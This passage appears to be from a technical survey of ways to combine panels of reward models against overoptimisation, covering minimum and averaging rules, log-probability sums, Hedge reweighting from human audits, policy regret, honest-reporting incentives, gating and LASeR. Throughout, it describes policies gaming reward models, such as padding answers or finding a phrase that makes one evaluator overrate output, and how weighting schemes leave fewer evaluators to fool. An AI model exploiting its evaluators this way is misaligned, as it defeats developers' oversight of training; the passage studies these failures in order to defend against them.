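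Armstrong later made a broader case against the minimum in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. Using the minimum ignores how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. If one important quantity has already fallen below zero, a system that maximises the minimum will give up almost all of another, however large, for a tiny chance of raising the first. Armstrong concludes that any good reason for using a minimum is knowledge about what can go wrong, and that a developer can do at least as well by building this knowledge into the candidates and then averaging.

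A commenter replied that this fails when an opponent chooses the true values. For example, if someone has placed landmines to do the most damage, a driver crossing that ground should expect the worst case. Optimisation against a panel of evaluators is somewhere between chance and an opponent. Training steers the policy towards outputs whose combined score is too high, so the errors on those outputs are worse than average, even though the policy has no intent to deceive.

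Caution can also waste effort where there is no danger. In the comments on Armstrong's original proposal, Wei Dai objected that a system which never resolves its uncertainty would keep spending resources on values that people might have held but do not. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out a practical version of this problem, which is that pessimistic rules meant for unfamiliar outputs also change the scores of familiar ones, where the reward model is fairly accurate, and may lead training to a worse policy.

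Dai and colleagues propose penalising only answers that contain tokens a model of the preference data treats as impossible at that point. In their experiment, the reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between answers without such tokens and 58.1% of comparisons between answers with them. The distinction seems useful because taking the minimum over evaluators applies the same caution to both groups.

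### Early experiments with cautious rules

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of reward-model ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. They compared the average, the minimum and a variance-penalised score,

r̄ − cV,

where V is again the variance of the scores across the evaluators and c sets the size of the penalty. For small c this is nearly the soft minimum with b = 2c. For larger c, the two behave very differently. In the trick, the variance is 19.36, so c = 0.5 gives 1.2 − 9.68 = −8.48, far below the lowest individual score.

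The variance penalises unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. The effective weight of evaluator i is (1 − 2c(rᵢ − r̄))/n, which turns negative when its score exceeds the average by more than 1/(2c), or one point here. The policy could then raise its total by lowering that evaluator's score. The soft minimum never has negative weights.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which changed the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In the main experiments, each reward model had 44 million parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. They ran everything once with clean labels and once with a quarter of the labels flipped.

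The best-of-K experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. All three rules improved the final gold score over the average result for a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels. With flipped labels, the gold score for the average peaked and then fell, while the minimum and the variance penalty (with c = 0.5) showed no overoptimisation.

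Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it and gave better final results than the average, but quality still fell eventually. With either rule, a small drift penalty of 0.01 prevented the fall without a noticeable loss in quality. A single reward model needed a drift penalty of 0.2, which made the policy perform much worse. The minimum and the variance penalty also helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy, and their benefit added to that of more training data.

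These results support using an ensemble more strongly than they support any one rule for combining scores, since the average did about as well as the alternatives in best-of-K with clean labels. They also come from small models that share their pretraining and labels. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues later found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not remove the failures that all members share.

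Scoring every answer with five reward models also takes about five times as much computation as scoring it with one. WARM (weight-averaged reward models), a 2024 method by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, avoids this by fine-tuning several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaging their parameters, instead of their scores, to produce a single network. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the merged network's score only approximates the average of the separate scores, and the approximation works only if the models stayed close together during fine-tuning. Merging also removes the individual scores, so a developer can't take their minimum, measure their disagreement or change their weights for a particular output. Nor can the developer include a rule or a language-model judge in the merged network.

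### Adding up log-probabilities

Instead of changing how the scores are combined, a developer can transform each score first and then add. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation from the usual model of human preferences. They count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a reference answer for the same prompt. If the reference answer has score r_ref, the preference model gives the probability of this as

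P(good) = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The transformed score is the logarithm of this probability. The logarithm is used because of the drift penalty, which is λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The policy that maximises the average score u, minus this penalty, gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(u/λ), up to a constant. With u = log P(good) and λ = 1, the multiplier is P(good), so the trained policy produces answers as the starting model would if it kept only the good ones.

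When there are several properties, the aim is an answer that is good on all of them. If the judgments are independent for any given answer, the probability that it is good on every property is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the transformed scores, so adding these scores acts like a logical AND.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers. The first beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two properties. The second does so with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither. The first answer has a probability of 0.81 of being good on both properties and the second has 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

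If each reference answer in the five-evaluator example scores zero, the product of the probabilities is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, before the trick and 0.5% after it. The product falls because the 10-point gain can at most double one factor, while the losses nearly halve each of the other four.

The slope of the transformed score is 1 − P(good). An evaluator whose score is 10 points above its reference has almost no further influence, while one whose score is a point below has a slope of 0.73. Because the slope never exceeds 1, a broken evaluator does less damage than it would under a minimum. If one evaluator gives every answer the same very low score, it adds a constant to the sum, and the other evaluators still determine which answer wins. A minimum would give every answer that same low score, hiding the differences between them.

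Wang and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then compared the transformed sum with the best of several weighted sums of the raw scores. They counted an answer as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better in best-of-K, with up to 191 draws, and in reinforcement learning. It was already ahead when the policy had changed only a little, which they attribute to the AND effect. The gap widened later as results with the raw sum got worse.

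In runs that trained for one property at a time, the transformation also reduced two habits that training on raw scores had encouraged. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote fewer answers as lists, and those trained for harmlessness less often told users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The transformation needed a reference answer for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid with one fixed reference score for all prompts gave worse results than using the raw scores, since a reward model's zero point can vary between prompts.

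This experiment concerns a trade-off between two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, so the AND argument transfers poorly to a hedge, where several evaluators judge the same thing. Suppose that five identical evaluators each put the probability that an answer is good at 0.9. Multiplying their scores gives 0.59, because the product treats one repeated judgment as five independent ones. The limit on how much any single high score can contribute does carry over. The evidence for the method is also incomplete, because the larger reward model that measured success learned from the same preference data as the two used in training and may share some of their errors.

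### Six rules on the same answers

Afrin and Shihab measured the gain from averaging as part of a larger experiment that compared six combination rules on the same data. They used five reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions with known answers. They formed all 31 possible panels from the five reward models so that the effect of panel size would not depend on which models were in a panel. They fitted the rules on 120 problems and kept another 120 for the final test.

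Three of the rules were the average, the minimum and a variance-type penalty for disagreement. A fourth used the single reward model that had done best on the fitting problems. The fifth used minimum-variance weights that were non-negative and summed to one, calculated from covariance estimates shrunk towards a simpler pattern to reduce noise. The last was CARE, a method intended to separate quality from hidden factors that influence several judges at once.

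With all five reward models and 32 answers per problem, the results on the test problems were very close.

| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 | 7.5% |
| CARE | 11 | 9.2% |
| Average | 12 | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 13 | 10.8% |
| Disagreement penalty | 13 | 10.8% |
| Minimum-variance weights | 13 | 10.8% |

A perfect selector would have chosen a correct answer on 44 problems, so every rule missed most of the available correct answers. The three leading rules beat the average by one problem. The 95% interval for that advantage runs from −1.7 to 4.2 percentage points, and the intervals for CARE and the best single model also include zero.

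The rules differed more clearly in overstatement. The best single reward model overstated the quality of its choices by 0.104 more than the average did (interval 0.067 to 0.144). Only the minimum-variance weights did no worse than the average on this measure. Even the minimum, which has a reputation for caution, did worse. This is expected given its higher variance (0.45, against 0.2 for the average), because Afrin and Shihab centred the scores before measuring overstatement, which removes the minimum's constant downward bias but leaves its extra noise.

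Using several reward models mattered more than how the scores were combined. Minimum-variance weights cut overstatement by 0.126 compared with single reward models, only slightly more than the plain average did.

The comparison cannot show that the rules are equivalent. The interval for the three leading rules allows an advantage of four points, which would be large relative to the average's score of 10%. The test also covers only one task and one small generator, whose answers were correct about 3% of the time. Above all, it stops at 32 draws and involves no policy training. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the minimum and the variance penalty clearly outperformed the average only with noisy labels or under reinforcement learning without a drift penalty, and Afrin and Shihab's comparison includes neither condition.

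## Updating the weights by each evaluator's record

A developer who checks some outputs against human labels during training can learn from each check, or audit, which evaluators to trust. An evaluator's loss on an audit is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how wrong the evaluator was. If the audited item is a pair of answers, for example, the loss can be 1 when the evaluator prefers the answer that people rejected and 0 when it prefers the one they chose. A reweighting rule turns the record of past losses into weights for the next item. Computer scientists call the problem of choosing these weights prediction with expert advice. The experts can be any sources of predictions, and the theory holds however they work and however the items arise.

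### From weighted voting to Hedge

If one evaluator never makes a mistake, the halving algorithm will find it by dropping each evaluator that makes one. The algorithm follows the majority of the evaluators that remain. Whenever that majority is wrong, at least half of them are dropped, so a panel of eight makes at most three mistakes. If no evaluator is perfect, though, the algorithm eventually drops them all. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) solves this problem by keeping every evaluator, multiplying the weights of those that were wrong by a fixed factor below 1, and predicting by weighted vote.

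Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extend the method to any loss between 0 and 1 and call it Hedge. After an audit on which evaluator i has loss ℓᵢ, its new weight is

wᵢe^(−hℓᵢ) / (w₁e^(−hℓ₁) + … + wₙe^(−hℓₙ)).

The learning rate h is positive and sets how strongly each audit counts. Dividing by the sum keeps the total weight at one. Because the exponents add up over successive audits, each weight is proportional to its starting value times e^(−hLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the evaluator's total loss so far. The soft minimum uses the same exponential but applies it to the scores of a single output instead of the past errors that Hedge uses.

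Suppose three evaluators start with equal weights and h = 0.5. After ten audits, they have been wrong on 2, 4 and 5 items. Their weights are then proportional to e^(−1), e^(−2) and e^(−2.5), or 0.368, 0.135 and 0.082. Dividing by the sum, 0.585, gives weights of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

### How strongly each audit should count

The same ten audits lead to very different weights at other learning rates.

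| h | 2 errors | 4 errors | 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At h = 0, the record has no effect and the mixture stays a fixed average. At the other extreme, the mixture becomes follow-the-leader, a rule that always uses the evaluator with the smallest total loss.

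Follow-the-leader can fail badly. Suppose two evaluators take turns being wrong, and a small difference on the first item puts one of them ahead. The leader is then always the evaluator about to make a mistake, so the rule is wrong on every item after the first, although each evaluator is wrong on only half of them. A policy trained against the current leader could produce this pattern, because it would learn to exploit whichever evaluator had just taken over.

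When the evaluators' accuracy is stable, moving weight quickly to the one with the best record works well. In *From Many Models, One*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026) combined neural-network forecasts of US economic growth. Follow-the-leader and AdaHedge, a version of Hedge that sets h from the data, had substantially lower squared errors than conventional combinations such as the simple average, an exception to the forecast combination puzzle. Ballarin and colleagues also prove that if one forecaster has a lower expected loss than the rest and the losses come from a stable process, the methods' expected total loss exceeds that forecaster's by no more than a fixed amount, however long the forecasting continues. Evaluators' losses are less likely to be stable under optimisation, because the policy keeps changing what they have to judge.

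Bayesian updating is a special case of Hedge. Suppose each evaluator states a probability for the label, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. With h = 1, the factor e^(−loss) equals that probability, so Hedge multiplies each weight by it and renormalises. This is Bayes' rule, with the starting weights as the prior probabilities. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so if an evaluator gives probability zero to a label that occurs, its weight falls to zero and stays there.

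The same reading gives h a meaning when losses are 0 or 1. Suppose one evaluator is the right one to follow and errs at a known rate ε, independently on each item. Each error then multiplies the evaluator's likelihood by ε/(1 − ε) relative to a correct judgment, so h = log((1 − ε)/ε). An error rate of 38% gives an h of about 0.5, and an error rate of 10% gives about 2.2.

### The regret bound and its proof

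Regret here is Hedge's total loss minus the total loss of the best single evaluator on the same items. Hedge's loss on an item is the weighted average of the evaluators' losses. Freund and Schapire bound its regret for every possible sequence of losses, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the weights. The sharpest simple form is

regret ≤ √(T log n / 2),

where T is the number of audits, n is the number of evaluators and log is the natural logarithm.

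The proof tracks the total weight W before renormalising. W starts at 1, with 1/n for each evaluator. On each audit, W shrinks by the weighted average of the factors e^(−hℓᵢ). Hoeffding's lemma limits this average: for any numbers between 0 and 1 with mean m, the average of e^(−hℓ) is at most e^(−hm + h²/8). Multiplying over T audits gives

W ≤ e^(−hL + h²T/8),

where L is Hedge's total loss. But W is at least the weight of the best evaluator alone, which is e^(−hL*)/n if that evaluator's total loss is L*. Taking logarithms of both limits and rearranging gives

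L − L* ≤ (log n)/h + hT/8.

The first term accounts for regret from learning slowly, and the second for regret from overreacting to single items. They are equal at h = √(8 log n / T), and their sum is then √(T log n / 2). Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives a more elementary proof of a bound twice as large and leaves the sharper one as an exercise. Seldin also describes a matching lower bound. If all losses are coin flips, then for large T and n no rule can guarantee a smaller regret.

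With three evaluators and 200 audits, the best h is 0.21 and the bound is about 10.5 errors, or 5 percentage points. A panel of thirty would raise the bound only to 18.4 errors. The bound on regret per audit shrinks as 1/√T, so even a modest guarantee of 1 percentage point with three evaluators requires human labels for about 5,500 audits.

The bound improves if one evaluator is known to be good. Freund and Schapire show that if the best evaluator's total loss is at most B, a suitable h keeps the regret below √(2B log n) + log n. If the best of three evaluators makes at most 10 errors in 200 audits, the bound is 5.8. A developer can also give a trusted evaluator a larger starting weight w, and log(1/w) then replaces log n in the proof for comparisons with that evaluator.

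### The loss of the mixture and the loss of a random draw

The loss in this bound is the expected loss of a developer who draws one evaluator at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follows its judgment. Freund and Schapire call this the mixture loss, but a mixture criterion averages the evaluators' scores and makes one judgment from the result.

The weighted average of the evaluators' losses equals the loss of their averaged score when the loss is a straight-line function of the score. For example, three evaluators with weights of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that an answer is good, and people label it good. The absolute errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and their weighted average is 0.253. The averaged probability is 0.747, which also has an absolute error of 0.253. With squared errors, the weighted average is 0.112, but the averaged probability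 has a loss of only 0.064. For any convex loss, one whose graph never bends downwards, the loss of the average is at most the average of the losses, so the regret bound also covers the mixture.

The guarantee is weaker for a weighted vote with losses of 0 or 1. The vote can be wrong only if evaluators with at least half the weight are wrong, so the number of wrong votes is at most twice the bound on the loss. Littlestone and Warmuth find the same factor of two between their deterministic and randomised algorithms.

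A weighted sum of standardised scores lacks even this protection, because one evaluator's extreme score can outweigh all the others. Suppose the weights are the same, and the first two evaluators correctly favour answer A by one standard deviation each while the third favours B by seven. The sum favours B by 0.14 × 7 − 0.86 = 0.12, although the correct evaluators hold 86% of the weight. The developer can use the convex-loss guarantee by converting each score difference into a preference probability before averaging.

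### Following a change in the best evaluator

Hedge can be slow to shift weight away from an evaluator that has a good record but has become unreliable. Suppose that evaluator A makes no errors on the first 100 audits while evaluator B is wrong on half of them. With h = 0.5, B's weight falls to about e^(−25), or one part in 70 billion. Then the policy learns an exploit that A always misses but B always catches. Hedge needs another 50 audits to bring the two weights level, and until then the policy keeps training on scores that come mostly from A.

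Littlestone and Warmuth propose a variant in which no weight falls below a certain threshold. If the items divide into s segments with a different best predictor in each, the number of mistakes is at most a constant times s log n plus the sum of the best predictors' mistakes in their own segments. The algorithm does not need to be told where the segments begin.

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share rule (1998) achieves something similar with one extra step after each Hedge update. Every evaluator gives up a fraction a of its weight, and the other evaluators split it equally. If Hedge has just produced the weight vᵢ, the final weight is

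(1 − a)vᵢ + a(1 − vᵢ)/(n − 1).

With two evaluators and a = 0.01, B's weight never drops below 0.01. After the change, B overtakes A within eight audits.

The regret bound extends to this rule because fixed share is equivalent to running Hedge over every possible sequence of evaluators. A sequence with s switches gets the starting weight

(1/n) × (a/(n − 1))^s × (1 − a)^(T − 1 − s),

so sequences with few switches start with an advantage when a is small. As with a trusted evaluator, the logarithm of 1 over this starting weight replaces log n. For three evaluators, 200 audits, one switch and a = 1/199, this raises the bound from 10.5 errors to about 28. The comparison is also more demanding, because the benchmark may now change evaluators at the best possible moment.

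A weight of exactly zero is worse than a very small one, because multiplicative updates can never raise it, however well the evaluator later performs. This matters especially for gaming, because an evaluator that seems redundant on today's outputs may be the only one to catch the next fault the policy finds. Keeping such an evaluator takes little weight from the others. In the two-evaluator example, with h = 0.5 and a = 0.01, an evaluator that is always wrong keeps about 2.5% of the weight if the other is always right.

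### Where the labels come from

All of these guarantees need a true label for each audit. Scoring each evaluator by its agreement with the panel would be cheaper. A baseline in *Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation* (2025), a study of labelling data with several language models, sets each model's weight to the share of past items on which its label matched the panel's weighted vote.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) shows how such a shortcut can go wrong. Its example uses expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the true labels from the reports and estimating each reporter's reliability from those labels. One reporter is always right and all the others always give the opposite answer, so the method can settle on the majority view and be wrong on every item. A panel of reward models that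 all favour long answers would likewise make one another look reliable.

Labels can contain random mistakes without ruining the comparison. If each label is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the evaluators, an evaluator with a true error rate of 10% appears to err on 26% of items, and one with a true rate of 20% appears to err on 32%. The evaluators are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6, so their weights separate more slowly. Systematic mistakes are more serious, because if the human labellers also favour long answers, Hedge will move weight towards the evaluators that share this preference.

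Which items the developer audits also matters. Auditing only the outputs that evaluators doubt would miss overstatement, which occurs among the outputs they score highly. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, audit every decision whose confidence score falls below a moving threshold and a random fraction of the rest. They divide each observed error by the probability of auditing that item, so that a rarely audited type of item counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Their guarantee on the share of errors that escape auditing requires no assumptions about the data, but it depends on the random checks and weakens as these become rarer. They also learn multiplicative weights from the audited items, but these weights apply to cut-offs on one confidence score, not to a panel of evaluators.

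Random audits also protect estimates of quality when the judges are poor. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this by raising the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82 and, separately, by making all the judges fail together on about 8% of items. Its estimates stayed valid in both tests because their validity depends on the random human audits. Bad judges only increase the number of human labels needed for a precise estimate.

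Two other recent papers fit weights for language-model judges to outside labels without using Hedge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how much to rely on a judge when ranking models. In its simulations, the average weight on the judge approached one when the judge was perfect and zero when it was uninformative. *JudgeProfile* (2026) keeps a judge's scores for separate attributes of an answer fixed and refits the 87 weights that combine them, in one batch for each dataset. Average accuracy across 21 judges rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Much of the gain on one dataset came from obvious differences in style, but the average gain on the other 16 datasets was still 4 points. These results support reweighting by outside labels, but they don't show how well the weights work against a policy that is learning to exploit them.

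### A benchmark that may be too easy

Hedge is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best evaluator in the pool, but that evaluator may be bad. If the best of three evaluators is wrong on 40% of items, the bound on Hedge's average loss after 200 audits is 45%. Hedge also cannot respond to an error that all the evaluators make, because when every evaluator has the same loss on an item, each weight shrinks by the same factor and renormalising restores the old weights.

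Even with good evaluators, matching the best one can lose most of the benefit of mixing. Suppose three evaluators make independent errors on 20%, 22% and 24% of pairs. After 1,000 audits, with the h that minimises the bound, their typical weights are 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02. A weighted vote then always follows the first evaluator, so it is wrong on 20% of pairs and the policy has to fool only that evaluator. An equal vote is wrong on only 12.4% of pairs, those where at least two evaluators are wrong. Hedge therefore meets its guarantee but performs much worse than the fixed average it replaced.

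This happens because Hedge updates each evaluator's weight from its own errors, regardless of whether different evaluators err on the same items. Hao and Duan observe similar concentration in simulations of a closely related rule, where the most accurate of five reporters receives more than 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. This suits their aim of identifying the best reporter, but it is a drawback for a mixture meant to resist gaming. A developer can limit the concentration by blending the Hedge weights with equal weights, or use multiplicative updates driven by gradients, which can compete with the best fixed mixture.

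### When the outputs respond to the weights

The regret bound compares Hedge with the best evaluator on the sequence of items that occurred. In policy training, different weights would have produced different outputs and so a different sequence. The bound still holds for the observed items, but it does not show how well the best evaluator would have done if the developer had used that evaluator from the start.

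Suppose a panel has two evaluators, A and B, and only B rewards padding. As long as B has noticeable weight, the policy pads its answers. Padding hides mistakes, so both evaluators misjudge the same 40% of audited items. Their records are identical, so Hedge never changes the weights. Over 200 audits, each evaluator makes 80 errors and so does the mixture, so the regret is zero. If the developer had used A alone, the policy would have had no reason to pad, and A would have misjudged only 10 of the 200 items, or 5%.

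Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced policy regret in 2012 to capture this difference. "Policy" here means the learner's way of choosing, not the model under training. Policy regret compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had made the same choice every time and the environment had responded to that choice. In the padding example, the ordinary regret is 0 and the policy regret is 70 errors.

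Hedge can also give a flawed evaluator too much weight. An evaluator with a low weight may look accurate because the policy has had little reason to exploit its flaws. Hedge then raises its weight, and the policy starts to exploit them. Later audits will reveal the errors and bring the weight down again, but by then the policy has already trained on the inflated scores.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the environment has unlimited memory and the learner sees only the loss of its own choice. An early choice may have permanent consequences that the learner could not foresee. If the environment's memory covers only a limited number of past rounds, the learner can repeat each choice for a block of rounds longer than that memory and treat each block as one round of an ordinary algorithm.

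A policy in training has a long memory, because its parameters carry the effects of all its earlier updates. To apply the block method, a developer could start each training run from the same model, hold the evaluators' weights fixed throughout the run, and update them only after auditing the result. Each update would then require a full training run. With only a handful of runs, the guarantee would be too weak to be of much use.

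### Sources that gain from exaggerating

So far, we have assumed that an evaluator's scores don't depend on how the developer sets the weights. This assumption is reasonable for a frozen reward model, but not for a paid worker or a company whose income depends on the weight its judgments receive. Hao and Duan study reporters who state a probability that one answer is better than another and want to maximize their total weight over time. They prove that Hedge with squared loss gives these reporters a reason to lie.

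Suppose a reporter believes that the first answer is better with probability q and reports r. The expected factor on the reporter's weight is

q e^(−h(1 − r)²) + (1 − q) e^(−hr²).

An honest report, r = q, minimises the expected squared loss. But the weight is a convex exponential function of the loss, so risking a large loss for a chance of a very small one can raise the expected weight. Setting the derivative of the expected weight to zero shows that a reporter who believes 0.7 maximises it by reporting 0.72 when h = 0.21, 0.75 when h = 0.5 and 0.93 when h = 2. An honest report maximises the expected weight only when the belief is 0, ½ or 1.

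At h = 0.5, reporting 0.75 instead of 0.7 raises the expected weight by only 0.1% per audit. Over 200 independent audits with the same belief, the gain compounds to 22%. A small learning rate therefore reduces the incentive to misreport, but it also slows the weights' response to real differences in accuracy.

The remedy that Hao and Duan propose is to multiply each weight by

1 − α × (squared loss),

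where the constant α plays the role of h. The expected squared loss is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), and the expected weight now falls in a straight line as this rises, so the honest report maximises it. They prove a regret bound of 3√(T log n / 2), three times the best bound for Hedge. For three reporters and 200 audits, this is 31. The analysis by Freund and Schapire already allows this linear update and gives a tighter figure of about 22.

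The proof shows that honest reporting maximises a reporter's expected weight before normalising, but influence over the mixture depends on the reporter's share of the total weight. A dishonest report can sometimes increase that expected share. Suppose two reporters have equal weights, α is 0.4 and the rival always reports 0.9. A reporter who believes 0.7 maximises its expected share after the next audit by reporting about 0.67. Reporting low helps most when the rival is badly wrong, which is also when the reporter can gain the most share.

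Random errors in the labels only slightly weaken the incentive to report honestly. If the label is wrong with probability at most ε, independently of the reports, Hao and Duan's result implies that an evaluator's best report is within ε of its true belief.

They also tested the method by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to recognise whether radio channels were busy. The new rule gave better results than Hedge, the median and several other ways of combining the reports. The reporters were radio sensors with different levels of noise and bias, not language-model judges. The items came from recorded transmissions, so the model in training could not steer the audits towards the reporters' weak spots.

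## Choosing weights for each item judged

An evaluator can be good at judging mathematics and poor at judging fiction. Suppose that half the items are mathematics and half are fiction, that one evaluator's errors have variance 1 on mathematics and 4 on fiction, and that a second evaluator's errors have variance 4 on mathematics and 1 on fiction. Their overall records are equally good, so they give Hedge, or any other rule that uses the same weights for both kinds of item, no basis for favouring either evaluator. If the errors are independent, giving a weight of 0.8 to the evaluator better suited to each item and 0.2 to the other would reduce the mixture's error variance from 1.25 under equal weights to 0.8.

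A gating function sets weights in this way. It reads features of the item x, such as its topic or length, computes a number zᵢ(x) for each evaluator, and turns these numbers into weights:

gᵢ(x) = e^(zᵢ(x)/T) / (e^(z₁(x)/T) + … + e^(zₙ(x)/T)).

The weights are positive and sum to one, so the result is a mixture criterion for each item. The constant T sets how evenly the gate spreads the weight. As T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the evaluator with the largest z. This limit is hard selection, which saves computation because only the selected evaluator has to run. Larger values of T give soft gating.

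The table compares the options on a mathematics item. In the last column, the policy has found a phrase that makes the mathematics evaluator overrate an answer by 5 points.

| Weights | Error variance if the gate is right | Error variance if it mistakes the item for fiction | Rise in score from the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Soft (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Hard selection | 1 | 4 | 5 |

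With these weights, soft gating beats equal weights if the gate is wrong on fewer than 1 in 4 items, while hard selection beats them only if it is wrong on fewer than 1 in 12. The last column matters more for gaming. A gate that improves accuracy on ordinary items also concentrates the weight on fewer evaluators, so the policy has fewer to fool on each item.

### What the gate reads

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built an early gated reward model, ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It predicts 19 ratings of an answer, such as helpfulness and correctness, and a small neural network, the gate, converts the prompt into 19 weights. They argued that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with mathematics. These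 weights mostly trade off different goals, but a mixture used as a hedge against gaming can have the same kind of gate. Most of the ratings favoured wordy answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one. They chose each multiple to remove the rating's correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. The reward model that supplied its main network scored 83.6. The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the ratings and the verbosity correction changed too, and it involved no policy training.

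ArmoRM's gate takes only the prompt as input, so every candidate answer to that prompt gets the same weights. If a gate also takes the answer as input, the policy can influence the weights, and the evaluators' constant offsets no longer cancel when answers to the same prompt are compared. If one evaluator scores everything 3 points higher than another, an answer that shifts 0.2 of the weight from the lower scorer to the higher one gains 0.6 points without being any better.

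The features of an answer can also help predict which judges will score it poorly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, used human scores to train a separate predictor for each of ten language-model judges. Each predictor uses features such as length, complexity and topic to estimate whether its judge will agree with a human expert on the item. The system keeps the judges with the highest estimates and weights them by those estimates. Gemini 2.0 Flash too often gave full marks to long answers that their source documents did not support, and the system selected it least often for long answers.

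On this task, the system's rank correlation with human scores was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges. Fixed weights fitted by regression reached 0.65, so most of the gain did not require separate weights for each item.

### LASeR, step by step

Labels for training a gate are expensive. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) tries to do without them by treating the choice of reward model as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner picks one option at a time and sees only that option's payoff.

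In the main experiments, the pool contained four reward models of 7 billion parameters each, and the policy was Llama-3-8B. LASeR begins with a batch of 16 prompts. It takes the policy's embedding of each prompt (a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text) and averages these over the batch to get a context vector c. It then selects the reward model k with the largest value of

cᵀθₖ + α√(cᵀAₖ⁻¹c), where θₖ = Aₖ⁻¹bₖ.

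This formula is called LinUCB, for linear upper confidence bound. The first term is a linear prediction of the payoff from using model k on this kind of batch. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when LASeR has rarely used model k on similar batches. The constant α scales the bonus.

The policy writes 30 answers to each prompt, and the selected model scores them. LASeR forms 10 pairs of answers per prompt and trains the policy to make the higher-scoring answer of each pair more probable relative to the other, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The payoff u is the negative of the training loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 by comparison with earlier batches. LASeR then updates the selected model's record:

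Aₖ ← Aₖ + ccᵀ,  bₖ ← bₖ + uc.

The matrix Aₖ starts as the identity and records the contexts in which LASeR has used the model, while bₖ accumulates the payoffs.

A one-dimensional case shows how the bonus works. Let c always be 1, α be 1 and b start at zero. After n uses, the predicted payoff is the total payoff divided by n + 1, and the bonus is 1/√(n + 1). Suppose LASeR has used model A eight times with an average payoff of 0.6, and model B three times with an average of 0.5. The predicted payoff plus the bonus is 0.867 for A and 0.875 for B, so LASeR tries B despite its lower average. If B's payoff is 0.5 again, its sum falls to 0.847 and LASeR returns to A.

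The table shows average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks after training.

| Source of preferences | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning on human answers only) | 71.83% |
| Average of the four scores | 73.65% |
| Four scores with multiplicative weights | 74.05% |
| Model ranked best on RewardBench | 74.87% |
| Each model in turn | 74.95% |
| Best single model in hindsight | 75.13% |
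| Pairs on which the models agree most | 75.41% |
| LASeR | 76.32% |

LASeR gained 2.67 points over the score average and 1.45 over the leaderboard's best model. On open-ended prompts, with a language model as judge, its answers won 72.69% of comparisons against the score average and 56.34% against the leaderboard's best model. Training on school mathematics took about half as long as with the score average, mainly because LASeR runs one reward model per batch instead of four.

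LASeR's gain over the score average may come partly from a weakness in that baseline. Nguyen and colleagues note that averaging is sensitive to differences in scale between the reward models. The ensemble based on agreement avoids this problem, and it came within 0.91 points of LASeR.

The gain on reasoning also does not seem to depend on matching reward models to items. A bandit that does not use the context averaged 76.39%, slightly better than LinUCB. The context may matter more for varied prompts. On a collection of real chatbot conversations, LASeR used one reward model for about half of the mathematics prompts but favoured two others for creative writing.

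### A selector rewarded for low training loss

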